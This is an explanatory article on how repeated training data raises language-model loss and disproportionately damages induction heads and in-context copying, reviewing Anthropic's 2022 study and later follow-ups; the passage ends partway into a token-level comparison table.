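# How Repeated Training Data Damages Induction Heads and Copying in Language Models

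## How a language model copies from its context, and what "repeated data" means

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large collection of documents to predict text. Some of those documents are nearly always repeated, either because a filter missed the duplicates or because developers chose to repeat a good source, such as Wikipedia. This repetition can harm the model far more than the share of repeated text would suggest. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (Hernandez, Brown and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, provides the main evidence. It found the heaviest damage in the model's ability to copy from the text it is currently processing, and in induction heads, the internal components that do the copying.

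### Tokens, loss and attention heads

A language model receives text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. The tokenizer in the Anthropic study has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and splits the surname "Dursley" into three, [D][urs][ley]. At every position, the model gives each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. This is called next-token prediction, and it is the entire basic training task. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually come next. The text available to the model while it predicts is its context, which can be up to 8,192 tokens long in these models.

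Loss measures how badly a model predicted the text. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed, measured in nats. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 nats, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The loss is 0 when the model is certain of the right token, as it is throughout text it has memorized completely. Hernandez and colleagues put the loss of a model with 800 million parameters at roughly 2.0 nats per token on ordinary text, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% for the correct token. A model half that size has a loss of roughly 2.2, so doubling the parameters lowers the loss by only 0.2 nats.

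Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token position and updates these vectors layer by layer. Attention heads are the parts that carry information from one position to another, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, separated their work into two operations. One decides where the information comes from. The head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at that position and every earlier one, and positions whose keys match the query well get a larger share of attention, with all the shares adding up to one. The other operation decides what moves. If $A_{ij}$ is the share that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, the head adds

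$$W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j$$

to the vector at position $i$, where $W_V$ and $W_O$ are matrices of parameters. To say that a head "attends to" a token means that this share is large, and nothing more. A circuit is a group of such parts that together carry out a computation one can describe.

### Copying the name "Dursley"

Researchers in this area like to use the first paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, because its names recur so often. It begins with "Mr and Mrs Dursley", and two sentences later comes "Mr Dursley". Suppose the context breaks off partway through that second mention, after [D][urs]. Elhage and colleagues worked out from the parameters of a small two-layer model how it arrives at [ley]:

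1. The first layer contains a previous-token head. At every position it attends to the position just before and adds a record of what it finds there. The first [ley] in the paragraph therefore carries a tag meaning "the token before this one was [urs]".
2. The second layer contains the induction head. At the current token, the second [urs], its query encodes [urs]. Its keys come from the tags, so the best match is the first [ley], and the head attends there.
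3. The head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to. (A logit is the raw score that the model converts into a probability.) [ley] becomes more likely.

The circuit needs the shifted keys because a head that matched [urs] with [urs] directly would attend to the earlier [urs], one token before the answer. The circuit computes the rule [A][B] … [A] → [B]. If the current token has not appeared before, the induction head attends to the first token in the context and does almost nothing.

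In a comment published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, tested how complete this description is. Scherlis took a two-layer model and replaced the previous-token head's attention with an idealized pattern that attended only to the preceding token. This avoided 99% of the increase in loss that removing the head would have caused. For the induction head, a pattern that allowed only exact matches avoided about 65%, and letting it match on two preceding tokens avoided another 10%. The description therefore fits the previous-token head almost exactly, but the induction head does something more, probably including some looser matching between tokens of similar meaning.

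### Skip-trigrams, and why one layer is not enough

A transformer with a single attention layer also copies, but more crudely. Elhage and colleagues showed that an attention-only version of such a model amounts to a table of bigrams (which token tends to follow which) and a set of skip-trigrams. A skip-trigram links a source token anywhere earlier in the context, the current token, and a next token whose probability the source changes.

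"Potter" splits into [Pot][ter], and Hernandez and colleagues write the pattern that helps predict its later appearances as [Pot][ter] … [Pot] → [ter]. This looks the same as the induction rule, but the mechanism is different. At the second [Pot], the head attends back to [ter] because the parameters already encode that [ter] is a plausible successor to [Pot], and it then raises the probability of [ter]. This does not depend on whether the earlier [ter] came after a [Pot], so a [ter] from some other word would work just as well. The head would help little with a made-up name whose tokens were never adjacent in the training text.

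The method also uses many heads and is somewhat imprecise. In the one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined, 10 of the 12 heads appeared to be copying heads. Each head uses separate matrices to determine where it attends and which tokens it promotes, so it cannot adjust every three-token combination independently. If one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

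A single layer can't implement the real rule because induction requires the share of attention that goes to [ley] to depend on the token before it, [urs]. A head computes that share from the vectors at the current position and the attended position, and the vector at [ley] contains no information about [urs] until a head in an earlier layer puts it there.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) formally proved this intuition in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. The task is to output, for each token, the token that followed its most recent earlier occurrence. A one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, vectors of length $m$ and $p$ bits of numerical precision can solve it on sequences of $n$ tokens only if $hmp$ grows at least in proportion to $n$.

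The proof uses a problem from communication theory. Alice holds $k$ bits and Bob wants one of them. Alice doesn't know which one and may send only a single message, so the message must be at least $k$ bits long to guarantee that Bob gets the right answer. The two can build a token sequence together, with Alice's bits in every second place. Bob fills the places in between, with a question mark just before the bit he wants and zeros elsewhere, and one more question mark ends the sequence. A model that solves the induction task must output the bit Bob wants at the end. But a head in a single layer only forms a weighted average over positions, and Alice can summarize her part of that average in about $mp$ bits. With $h$ heads, her message takes about $hmp$ bits, so $hmp$ must be at least roughly $k$, which is about half of $n$.

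Two layers are enough with a fixed number of heads and a fixed vector length, and only the precision has to grow, logarithmically with $n$. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) shows that two layers are also enough when the rule has to match several preceding tokens instead of one.

The requirement is "normally" two layers because one can build the shift into the architecture. Olsson and colleagues did this with what they called smeared keys, giving each head a trainable number $\alpha$ that mixes a position's key with the key of the position before it:

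$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\sigma$ maps $\alpha$ into the range from 0 to 1. One-layer models with this change got much better at using their context. Ordinary one-layer models never did, because they lacked the identity of the preceding token.

### The prefix-matching score

Identifying a circuit directly from the parameters is practical only in very small models. For larger models, Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and its output must raise that token's logit. The test is strict because the tokens are random, so learned statistics about which tokens usually follow others don't help.

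The prefix-matching score measures the attention half of this definition. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, give it as a formula. Show the model a random sequence $x$ of $|x|$ tokens twice in a row. For head $h$ in layer $l$, the score is

$$\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i=|x|+1}^{2|x|}\alpha^{(h,l)}\!\left(x_i,\;x_{i-(|x|-1)}\right)$$

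where $\alpha^{(h,l)}(x_i, x_j)$ is the share of attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$. The index $i-(|x|-1)$ looks fussy, but it just means "go back one full copy, then forward one token".

With three tokens, the model receives [fox][tax][rim][fox][tax][rim], and the sum runs over positions 4, 5 and 6. The target from the second [fox], at position 4, is the first [tax], at position 2. The targets from positions 5 and 6 are positions 3 and 4. If the head gives these three targets 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 of its attention, its score is the average, 0.8. A perfect previous-token head scores 0 because it always attends one place back, while the target is always two places back. Aoyama and colleagues use 50 random tokens in practice, and at that length a head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.014.

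Prefix-matching scores form a continuum, so any cutoff for calling something an induction head is a choice. The score also doesn't measure what the head does with the token it attends to. Olsson and colleagues found a head in a 13-billion-parameter model with a prefix-matching score of 0.85 but a copying score of only 0.20 (on a scale from −1 to 1). This head helped with translation by attending to the word in an earlier English or French sentence that corresponded to the next word. In some of their larger models, a few heads matched prefixes well but lowered the probability of the matched token. A high score is therefore good evidence that a head performs the matching step, but only indirect evidence that it copies.

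### When the heads appear

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training and found that induction heads form abruptly and early, at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which for the large models is the first one or two percent of training. In the same period the models improve sharply at in-context learning, measured here as how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a context than at the 50th. This difference rises from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and then stays at that level in models of very different sizes, but ordinary one-layer models never reach it. On the Harry Potter paragraph, the models become much better at predicting the end of "Dursleys" and worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" has so far come before "Dursley" and they now predict [D]. In small models, removing the induction heads removes much of the in-context learning. For large models the evidence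 was correlational, and later researchers dispute how much of in-context learning these heads account for.

None of these 34 models saw the same training data twice, but they still learned to exploit repetition within their context. Repeated data, in the usual sense, is only one of several things that "repetition" can mean.

### Four things called repetition

In Anthropic's 2022 study, Hernandez and colleagues repeated a subset of the training data. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens. In a typical run, 90 billion came from text the model saw once, and the other 10 billion came from a small random sample shown repeatedly. For example, the sample might hold 100 million tokens, with each document appearing 100 times. The repeated fraction is the share of all training tokens that come from the sample, counting every copy. In this example it is 10%, and the repeat count is 100. A sample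 of 10 million tokens shown 1,000 times has the same repeated fraction but a much higher repeat count.

Repeating a whole corpus is different from repeating a small part of it. The same researchers trained their Python models for 2.2 epochs, where an epoch is one full pass through the corpus. Each document then appears about the same number of times, so no small group of texts is especially worth memorizing.

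Near duplicates are copies with changes, such as when programmers fork a codebase and edit a few files, or paste the same example into many projects. Semantic duplicates share content but not much wording, like two newspapers' rewrites of one agency report. An exact-match search misses both. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, includes one account in which models piece together memories from partly overlapping passages. If that account is right, both kinds of duplicate still matter for memorization, and the number of exact copies understates how often a model has effectively been trained on a text.

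Induction heads use in-context repetition, in which a name, phrase or pair of tokens recurs within a single context, as [D][urs][ley] does in the Harry Potter paragraph. This kind of repetition is common in ordinary prose, and removing duplicate documents does not eliminate it.

The first three kinds are all cross-document repetition. The copies normally appear in separate contexts, perhaps billions of tokens apart in training. An induction head processing the second copy cannot attend to the first, so only the model's parameters can carry information from one to the other.

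### Memorization and generalization

A model can predict a training text well because its parameters have stored something specific to that text (memorization) or because it has learned a rule that also works on new text (generalization). *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) makes much the same distinction between reproducing training text verbatim and using underlying patterns to produce something new.

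The usual test for memorization is simple. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) applies it by giving the model the opening of a training text and checking whether it continues word for word. This catches a good deal, but it can mislead. As Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, point out, a model may give the correct sum of two numbers whether or not that sum was in its training data. They propose counting bits instead. Let $\hat\theta$ be the model under study and $\theta$ a reference model, in practice a larger one trained on much broader data. The memorized information about a text $x$ is then roughly

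$$-\log_2 p(x\mid\theta)\;+\;\log_2\max\{\,p(x\mid\hat\theta),\;p(x\mid\theta)\,\}$$

This quantity is how much shorter an ideal compression scheme could make the text once the studied model is available alongside the reference. If a passage takes 400 bits with the reference model and 100 with the studied model, the studied model has memorized about 300 bits of it. If the studied model does no better than the reference, the quantity is zero. Anything both models can predict, like the answer to an easy sum, mostly cancels out. For models of the GPT family, Morris and colleagues estimate a total capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter, so memorized text uses up part of a limited capacity.

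A good language model has to memorize some rare facts, because it can't derive them from general rules.

Copying from context is a form of generalization, even though the output is a verbatim repeat. Hernandez and colleagues' reason is that the operation does not depend on the content of the text. An induction head applies the rule [A][B] … [A] → [B] whatever A and B are, to nonsense as readily as to prose. Skip-trigram copying generalizes less, because it works only for pairs that the training text has made plausible.

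The Harry Potter paragraph is one of the best-known openings in modern fiction, so a large model may well have memorized it. When such a model completes the second "Dursley", the token [ley] could come from the context or from memory of the book, and the loss on that token is the same either way. Changing the name to "Dursbeck" throughout separates the two explanations, because memory of the book doesn't help with the new ending. An induction head can still predict it from the first "Dursbeck" alone.

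## How much a small repeated subset raises a model's loss

In datasets with duplicates, the share of training that goes to repeated text usually varies with the number of times each text appears. Hernandez and colleagues separated the two by changing only the repeat count within each series of runs and holding the repeated fraction fixed.

### One token budget, different numbers of copies

Each language model trained on 100 billion tokens drawn from a pool of 400 billion. Heavily filtered web pages made up 55% of the pool and internet books 32%, with smaller amounts of Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and similar sources. In the main series, 10% of the training tokens came from the repeated subset. If $T$ is the number of training tokens, $f$ the fraction that comes from the repeated subset and $R$ the number of times the subset is repeated, the subset holds $fT/R$ tokens.

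The headline case is the earlier example of 100 million tokens, or 0.1% of the budget, shown 100 times. Other repeat counts divide the same 10 billion repeated tokens differently:

| Repeat count | Tokens in the repeated subset | Subset as a share of the budget | Distinct tokens in the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 billion | 1% | 91 billion |
| 100 | 100 million | 0.1% | 90.1 billion |
| 1,000 | 10 million | 0.01% | 90.01 billion |
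| 10,000 | 1 million | 0.001% | 90.001 billion |

From 100 repeats onward, the amount of distinct text hardly changes, but the loss still differs noticeably across the last three rows. Reduced variety alone can't explain this difference, so the arrangement of the copies must also affect the loss.

The researchers tested every model on held-out text that contained none of the repeated documents. The models spanned three orders of magnitude in size, and repeated documents made up 1% to 90% of their training data.

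### Effective model size

A rise in loss of a tenth or two of a nat is hard to interpret by itself, so Hernandez and colleagues converted it into parameters. They trained control models of many sizes without the repeated subset and fitted a power law to their losses. A damaged model's effective model size is the size at which a control model would have the same loss, according to this fit. For example, if repetition raises an 800-million-parameter model's loss from 2.0 nats to 2.2, and a 400-million-parameter control model would have a loss of 2.2, the damaged model's effective size is half its real size.

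In the main example, the 800-million-parameter model damaged by repeated data performed about as well as a 400-million-parameter model, according to the paper's abstract, or nearly the same as a 340-million-parameter model, according to its results section. A developer would still have to pay to train and run the full-size model. Hernandez and colleagues judged this to be much worse than if the model had never trained on the 10% of tokens that came from repeated data.

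The damage grows quickly as the repeated fraction increases. At the worst repeat count, 50% repeated data reduced the effective size of an 800-million-parameter model by a factor of 10, to about 80 million parameters. For 90% repeated data, the paper gives a factor of 73, or about 11 million parameters. The effect of repetition is harder to isolate in these two cases than in the 10% case, because the training text also becomes less varied. At 90%, only 10 billion tokens are not repeated, and that shortage probably causes some of the damage.

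### Worst at a middling repeat count

When the repeated fraction of the training data is fixed, loss on unseen text rises and then falls as the repeat count increases. For the 800-million-parameter model with 10% repeated data, it peaks at roughly 100 repeats. A large subset repeated a few times and a tiny subset repeated thousands of times both do less harm. The researchers suspected that at intermediate repeat counts, the model can memorize the subset but uses much of its capacity to do it.

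The hump in loss occurs at fewer repeats for larger models. With the repeat count fixed at about 120, loss follows the usual power law as models grow to around 100 million parameters, then departs from it. The departure begins at about the size where models start to fit the repeated subset far better than unseen text. A developer who tested the data mixture only on small models would therefore have missed the problem.

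Some of the same runs show double descent during training. With 90% repeated data, the 800-million-parameter model's loss on unseen text fell at first, rose in the middle of training, then fell again. With 50% repeated data, loss in the worst-affected runs levelled off for a long stretch instead of rising. The size of the subset is fixed within a run, so the number of repeats grows with training, entering the harmful range and then partly leaving it. One-layer attention-only models also show double descent on repeated data, so it does not require a deep network.

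Hernandez and colleagues summarized the harmful range as a band of repeat counts. For each repeated fraction they took the points on either side of the hump where the damage was half its maximum on a logarithmic scale, then averaged across fractions. Each edge of the band fits a power law,

$$E = kN^{\alpha},$$

where $E$ is the repeat count and $N$ the number of parameters. The lower edge has $k = 4.2\times10^{6}$ and $\alpha = -0.56$, and the upper edge has $k = 5.1\times10^{7}$ and $\alpha = -0.50$. At 800 million parameters the band runs from about 43 repeats to about 1,800. At 175 billion parameters, the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, it runs from about 2 to about 120. On this extrapolation, showing a subset to such a model just twice would already do substantial harm.

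That second prediction calls for caution, partly because it extends the fit to a model more than 200 times larger than the 800-million-parameter one. Each underlying curve had only six points, so the true peak could easily lie between two of them, and the 1% runs were too noisy to include. The fixed token budget is a bigger problem. With 100 billion training tokens, an 800-million-parameter model gets 125 tokens per parameter, while a 175-billion-parameter model would get fewer than one. Hernandez and colleagues expected the band to move if each model had a budget suited to its size, and they did not claim accurate boundaries even for their own setup. The prediction also does not carry over to repeating a whole corpus, where Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2025) found negligible changes in loss for up to four epochs at a fixed compute budget.

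### Python code and fine-tuning

The researchers repeated part of the experiment on a Python dataset, with half of the training tokens coming from the repeated subset. The hump appeared again and still moved with model size, but the fitted band was noisier and its two edges were no longer parallel. The fit still placed a model of about 200 billion parameters inside the harmful region when the subset is shown a second time. Possible reasons for the noise are that the Python fit averages two sets of runs while the text fit averages five, that the models also went through the main corpus 2.2 times, and that programmers copy so much code that the "unique" part probably contained many duplicates.

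The researchers also took models trained on ordinary text and tested them on Python, without further training, to measure their performance on unfamiliar material. Repetition hurt performance on Python slightly more than the loss on ordinary text would suggest. The extra damage was equivalent to multiplying the model's size by 0.84 at a 50% repeated fraction and by 0.75 at 90%. There was little extra damage at lower fractions. The results were noisy, so they averaged them over all model sizes.

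Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower kind of data, undid most but not all of the damage. The researchers took a model trained on repeated text at the most harmful repeat count and fine-tuned it on Python with no repeated subset. It did much worse than the control for several billion tokens, and it forgot the repeated text fairly quickly. Its final effective size was still 1.6 times smaller than that of a model trained on Python from scratch, so the earlier training was worse than none. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification. They had wondered whether repetition could explain why it sometimes happens, and they found that it can, but only after extreme repetition.

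The paper is slightly unclear about which pre-training result corresponds to the 1.6-fold loss from fine-tuning. One passage pairs it with pre-training on 50% repeated data, which cut effective size by a factor of 10, and another pairs it with 90% repeated data and a factor of 73. The fine-tuning result presumably belongs to only one of these. The caption of the fine-tuning plot gives 90%, so 73 is the likelier match.

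### What the 2022 experiments left open

Hernandez and colleagues list the fixed token count as their first limitation. They trained their models before DeepMind's Chinchilla study (2022), which changed how developers divide a compute budget between parameters and data and led to a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. By that standard, the 800-million-parameter model had six times too many tokens, and a model a thousand times smaller had thousands of times too many. Each damaged model had the same budget as its control, so the damage is real, but it was unclear how large it would be, or at what repeat count it would peak, in a realistic training run.

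The repeated subset was also a random sample. Developers who repeat data on purpose usually pick a good source, and the better text could offset some of the damage. Hernandez and colleagues thought it plausible that their results would hold for such data, but they didn't test this. They measured loss but not performance on downstream tasks such as answering questions, which does not always get worse when a model overfits. They also did not examine early stopping, dropout or weight decay, which are standard ways to limit overfitting. Using them heavily might reduce the damage.

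### The same experiment with compute-optimal budgets

Four years later, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) dealt with the first of these problems in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*. They trained six models with 34 to 344 million parameters, using the architecture of Qwen3, an open-weight model family. The standard budget was 20 training tokens per parameter, and for most sizes they also tried a quarter, half, twice and four times that amount. The text came from FineWeb-Edu-Dedup, a filtered web corpus with many duplicates already removed. As in the original main series, the repeated fraction was 10%, and they scattered copies of the repeated documents at random through the rest. Repeat counts went as high as 20,000.

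In this setting too, loss peaked at an intermediate number of repeats. Across the 25 combinations of model size and token budget, loss at the worst repeat count was 1.0% to 4.2% above that of the control model, with a median of 3.1%. Loss often fell only slightly as the repeat count rose further. The peaks were only 0.7% to 2.7% above the higher end of each curve, so even a tiny subset repeated a huge number of times generally still raised loss somewhat.

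Since the peaks were broad and the tested repeat counts far apart, Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted a bell curve to the loss against the logarithm of the repeat count and took its centre as the worst repeat count. For the 34-million-parameter model this was about 1,400, with a repeated subset of only 50,000 tokens. For the 344-million-parameter model it was about 155, with a subset of 4.5 million tokens. The fit over all the runs is

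$$R^{\text{peak}} = 2.31\times10^{10}\,N^{-0.96},$$

so doubling the size of the model roughly halves the worst repeat count. The length of training made little difference to it. Evaluated at 800 million parameters, the formula gives about 66 repeats. Hernandez and colleagues had found the peak at roughly 100, using a different corpus and six times as many tokens per parameter, so the two studies agree quite well on where the danger lies for a model of that size.

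They agree less about how fast the peak moves. An exponent of −0.96 is much steeper than the −0.50 and −0.56 at the edges of the earlier band. Different token budgets probably don't explain the gap, since the length of training had little effect on the peak. The way of counting parameters may explain part of it. Qwen3-style models have a vocabulary of more than 150,000 tokens, and the matrices that store it account for 29 of the 34 million parameters in the smallest model and about half of those in the largest. Without those matrices, the models range from 5 million to 169 million parameters, a factor of 34 instead of 10. A line through only the smallest and largest models then has an exponent of about −0.62, which is close to the older values. This is a rough estimate, but it suggests that the exact exponent is unreliable.

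The formula also breaks down at large sizes. Above roughly 60 billion parameters it gives a worst repeat count below 1, which makes no sense. The reason is that the size of the most harmful subset grows as $N^{1.84}$ while the token budget grows only in proportion to $N$, so the subset eventually needs more than the 10% of the budget set aside for it. Chudnovsky and colleagues note this and treat the law as a trend within the range they tested. (Their abstract says that the most damaging amount of repeated data grows faster than compute. Their fitted exponent is 0.93, which makes it slightly slower than compute but faster than the token budget.)

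Each combination in this study was a single run, so there is no estimate of how much the loss would vary by chance. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, supply some of that for the low end of the curve. They trained 45-million-parameter models on web text, code and books, at about 18 tokens per parameter, with nine combinations of repeated fraction and repeat count and three runs of each. Every combination was worse than fresh data on every source. For a given model and token budget, their fitted formula for the increase in loss works out to

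$$\Delta L \propto f^{1.10}\,[R(R-1)]^{0.53}.$$

The increase in loss is therefore nearly proportional to the repeated fraction and, at higher repeat counts, to the repeat count as well. This formula has no peak, so it cannot hold at every repeat count. Chai and Xiong stopped at 32 repeats, far below the worst repeat count for models this small, so they saw only the range where loss rises with more repeats.

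They also tested whether copies do more harm when they are concentrated in fewer documents. In one setting, half the tokens came from a subset shown twice, and in the other, a third came from a subset shown four times. Both had the same amount of distinct text and the same total amount of extra copies, but the loss was 0.004 bits per byte (a measure that does not depend on how the tokenizer splits the text) higher in the second. The difference is small, but the repeat counts are low, and the much larger effects at higher counts go in the same direction.

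### How a 3% rise in loss wastes a third of the compute

Chudnovsky and colleagues argue that a 3% increase in loss is more serious than it sounds because it wastes a lot of compute. They measure this waste as compute-equivalent loss. To calculate it, they take the compute a run without repetition would need to reach the same loss as the model trained on repeated data, and divide it by the compute that model actually used. If the ratio is 0.67, the compute-equivalent loss is 0.33, meaning that 33% of the compute was wasted.

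To answer the question they fitted a curve to their six control models at 20 tokens per parameter:

$$L(C) = 2.365 + 6.647\times10^{5}\,C^{-0.317}.$$

$C$ is the training compute in floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). The first term, 2.365 nats, is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because text is never completely predictable. Only the second term shrinks with more training.

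The 344-million-parameter model used about $1.4\times10^{19}$ operations, for which the curve gives a loss of about 2.93 nats, made up of the floor and 0.56 nats that more compute can reduce. A compute-equivalent loss of 0.33 means that the damaged run did no better than a clean run with two-thirds of its compute. This corresponds to a rise of about 0.08 nats, which is 2.6% of the total loss but 13.5% of the reducible part. The reducible part shrinks slowly as compute grows, with an exponent of 0.317, so making up a 13.5% difference takes $1.135^{1/0.317}$, or about 1.5, times as much compute.

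At the worst repeat count, the compute-equivalent loss was 0.19 for each of the two smallest models, 0.21 for the next two, 0.26 at 153 million parameters and 0.33 at 344 million. If the repeated tokens had merely been useless, the effect would have been the same as shortening the run by 10%, which near the optimal budget should give a value of about 0.10. The measured values are two to three times that, so the repeated text also made the rest of the training less effective.

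The exact figures depend on the curve, and six points are barely enough to fit one with three free constants. The curve misses some of the control models by up to about 0.015 nats. For the largest model, an error of that size would shift the compute-equivalent loss by about 0.05. Chudnovsky and colleagues report that the 0.33 figure holds when they leave out any one of the six points, but they describe it as a point estimate. They also say that the smaller models are more uncertain because their losses are closer to the floor. This seems to be a slip, since on their own curve the 34-million-parameter model is about 2.4 nats above the floor and the largest model about 0.6. The result at 344 million parameters is therefore the most sensitive to the floor's true value. The finding that loss peaks at an intermediate repeat count doesn't depend on the curve.

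### Why half the parameters and a third of the compute are different measures

The two headline results, first a half and then a third, are in different units, so comparing them doesn't show that the damage was milder than it first appeared.

Effective model size compares models that saw the same number of tokens. Hernandez and colleagues equate a damaged 800-million-parameter model with a 400-million-parameter control, both trained on 100 billion tokens. The control used half the compute because it has half the parameters, but it saw 250 tokens per parameter, and a larger model trained on less data could have reached the same loss with less compute. The 2022 result therefore doesn't show that the damage is equivalent to losing half the compute.

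Compute-equivalent loss compares the damaged run with clean runs whose model size and token count shrink in proportion. Compute then grows with the square of model size, so two-thirds of the compute corresponds to about 82% of the parameters and 82% of the tokens. For the 344-million-parameter model, that is about 282 million parameters. This figure differs from an effective model size in the older sense, which keeps the token count fixed.

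The runs also differed in the size of the most harmful repeated subset, which was 100 million tokens for the 800-million-parameter model, over 20 times larger than for the 344-million-parameter model. The raw losses come from different texts and tokenizers. A proper comparison would require training both kinds of control on the same data. Chai and Xiong make a similar point about repetition research in general, that two studies can report opposite trends simply because they hold different quantities fixed or use different baselines.

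A repeated subset seems to raise loss less in larger models. With 20 tokens per parameter and half of them from a subset shown eight times, Chai and Xiong found that the rise in loss on web text fell from 0.032 bits per byte at 45 million parameters to 0.022 at 1.2 billion. Chudnovsky and colleagues reported compute-equivalent loss, which rises with model size. Converting their figures back into nats using their curve gives a worst-case rise in loss of about 0.17 for the smallest model and 0.08 for the largest. The two measures move in opposite directions because a larger model needs far more compute to recover each nat.

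## The damage to copying and to induction heads

The losses reported so far are averages over every token of ordinary text, so they can't show which of a model's abilities have suffered. Hernandez and colleagues looked for the damage by testing how well the affected models copy from their context and by measuring the attention patterns that copying normally relies on. Copying was far worse than the general loss would suggest. The attention patterns were also worse, but the evidence for this is weaker and does not hold for all the runs.

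### Eleven copies of one paragraph

The copying test measures a model's loss on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* repeated 11 times in a row. The paragraph has 1,463 characters, so the 11 copies take up roughly 4,000 tokens and fit within the 8,192-token context. A model has to predict the first copy in the ordinary way but can predict the other ten by copying, so its overall loss depends almost entirely on how well it copies. Suppose it averages 3 nats per token on the first copy. Its overall loss is about 0.36 if it then copies almost perfectly, at 0.1 nats per token, but stays at 3 if it cannot copy at all.

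For each model size and repeated fraction, the researchers converted the result at the worst repeat count into an effective model size. With a repeated fraction of 3%, effective model size on this test fell by up to a factor of 3 at several model sizes. On ordinary unseen text, the same repeated fraction reduced effective size by at most a factor of 1.15. For an 800-million-parameter model, halving the size raises the loss by about 0.2 nats, so a factor of 1.15 raises it by only about 0.04 nats, which a developer could easily overlook.

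Copying suffered more than general loss at every repeated fraction in the study. The excess was especially large between 3% and 20%.

### A model that gains nothing from further copies

A single score for all 11 copies doesn't show how the model fails, so the researchers also measured the loss on each copy, using two-layer models with a repeated fraction of 50%. In most of these models, the loss fell gradually as the copies accumulated. At the worst repeat count, it was much higher and did not fall at all, even after the text had appeared in the context several times.

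The flat line could also have come from a general weakness at using long contexts. By the last copy, the model is thousands of tokens into its context, and on ordinary text the damaged models' loss fell less from early positions to late ones. This general damage was milder than the damage to copying, but it might have accounted for some of the result.

Hernandez and colleagues therefore repeated the test with only the first 125 characters, about the length of the paragraph's opening sentence, so that the previous copy began only about 30 tokens back. The two-layer model still learned almost nothing from further copies, so distance was not the problem. However, half of this model's training tokens were repeated, and nothing so drastic happened at 3%.

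### Prefix-matching scores at low and high repeated fractions

The researchers ran the same comparison with the prefix-matching score, which measures how strongly a head attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence. They wanted to connect the loss of copying to the mechanism behind it, using a measure of internal structure that was separate from copying behaviour.

The paper gives two different results for a repeated fraction of 3%. Its summary reports an average reduction in effective model size of 32%, which matches the factor of 1.47 in a figure caption (1/1.47 is 0.68). The main text gives a factor of 2, or a 50% reduction, and does not explain the difference. The factor of 2 may refer to one badly affected model size instead of the average. Both factors exceed the factor of 1.15 for general loss. They are harder to compare with the factor of 3 for copying,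 because that was the largest reduction and 1.47 is an average.

The excess damage to prefix matching appears only at low repeated fractions, roughly 3% to 20%. The heads may also be damaged at higher fractions. At 50%, the effective size of an 800-million-parameter model on ordinary text is already down by a factor of 10, so prefix matching would have to suffer even more to count as disproportionately damaged. The test on unfamiliar Python code showed almost the opposite pattern, with the extra damage mostly at 50% and 90%. So a repeated subset does not damage every ability that depends on generalization in the same proportion.

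One small model, with 1.5 million parameters and a repeated fraction of 50%, breaks the pattern because it completely lost its ability to copy the paragraph. It is probably one of the two-layer models from the copy-by-copy test. Its general loss matched that of a 30,000-parameter model, a 50-fold reduction, while its prefix-matching score matched that of a 2,000-parameter model, a 750-fold reduction. Hernandez and colleagues call the prefix-matching evidence less conclusive than the copying evidence and claim only that prefix matching is disproportionately damaged in some cases, which is about as much as the results support.

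### How a score becomes a model size

The claim that the damage is disproportionate depends on converting three different measures into numbers of parameters. For general loss, Hernandez and colleagues could use their power law. For the copying test, they interpolated between neighbouring control models, because it wasn't obvious how to extend the curve beyond them. For prefix matching, they drew a straight line through the control models' scores.

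This conversion depends on how steeply the control models' scores change with size. In an invented example, doubling a control model's size raises its prefix-matching score by 0.02, so a damaged model that scores 0.02 too low has an effective size of half its real size. If doubling raised the score by 0.10 instead, the same shortfall would reduce its effective size by only about 13%. An ability that improves slowly with size can therefore look badly damaged after a small drop in performance. There is no obvious better way to compare nats with shares of attention, but a factor of 3 on one test and 1.15 on another do not by themselves mean that the first ability fell further in absolute terms.

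Interpolation also cannot place a model below the smallest control model, so it may understate severe damage to copying. A fitted straight line can extend below that size, which is presumably how the paper arrived at 2,000 parameters. Not counting the vocabulary's parameters, a standard transformer layer of that size would have vectors only about 13 numbers long. It makes more sense to read the figure as "far below anything in the control series" than as the size of a real model.

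Taking the worst repeat count for each model also tends to exaggerate the effect, because each curve has only a few points and the highest of several noisy measurements is usually too high. This matters more for a test on a single paragraph than for the loss on a large body of text. But noise is unlikely to explain the whole effect on copying, because the researchers found that copying loss peaked at fewer repeats in larger models, roughly in line with the peak in general loss.

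### "Potters", "Dursley" and "unDursleyish"

Comparing the probabilities of individual tokens avoids the conversion. Hernandez and colleagues did this with one-layer and two-layer attention-only models, comparing a control model with one trained on 10% repeated data. The models processed the *Harry Potter* paragraph once, and the researchers looked mainly at names that recur in it. The last column here is the difference in loss, calculated from the probabilities.

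| Token to predict | Layers | Control model | Repeated-data model | Extra loss (nats) |
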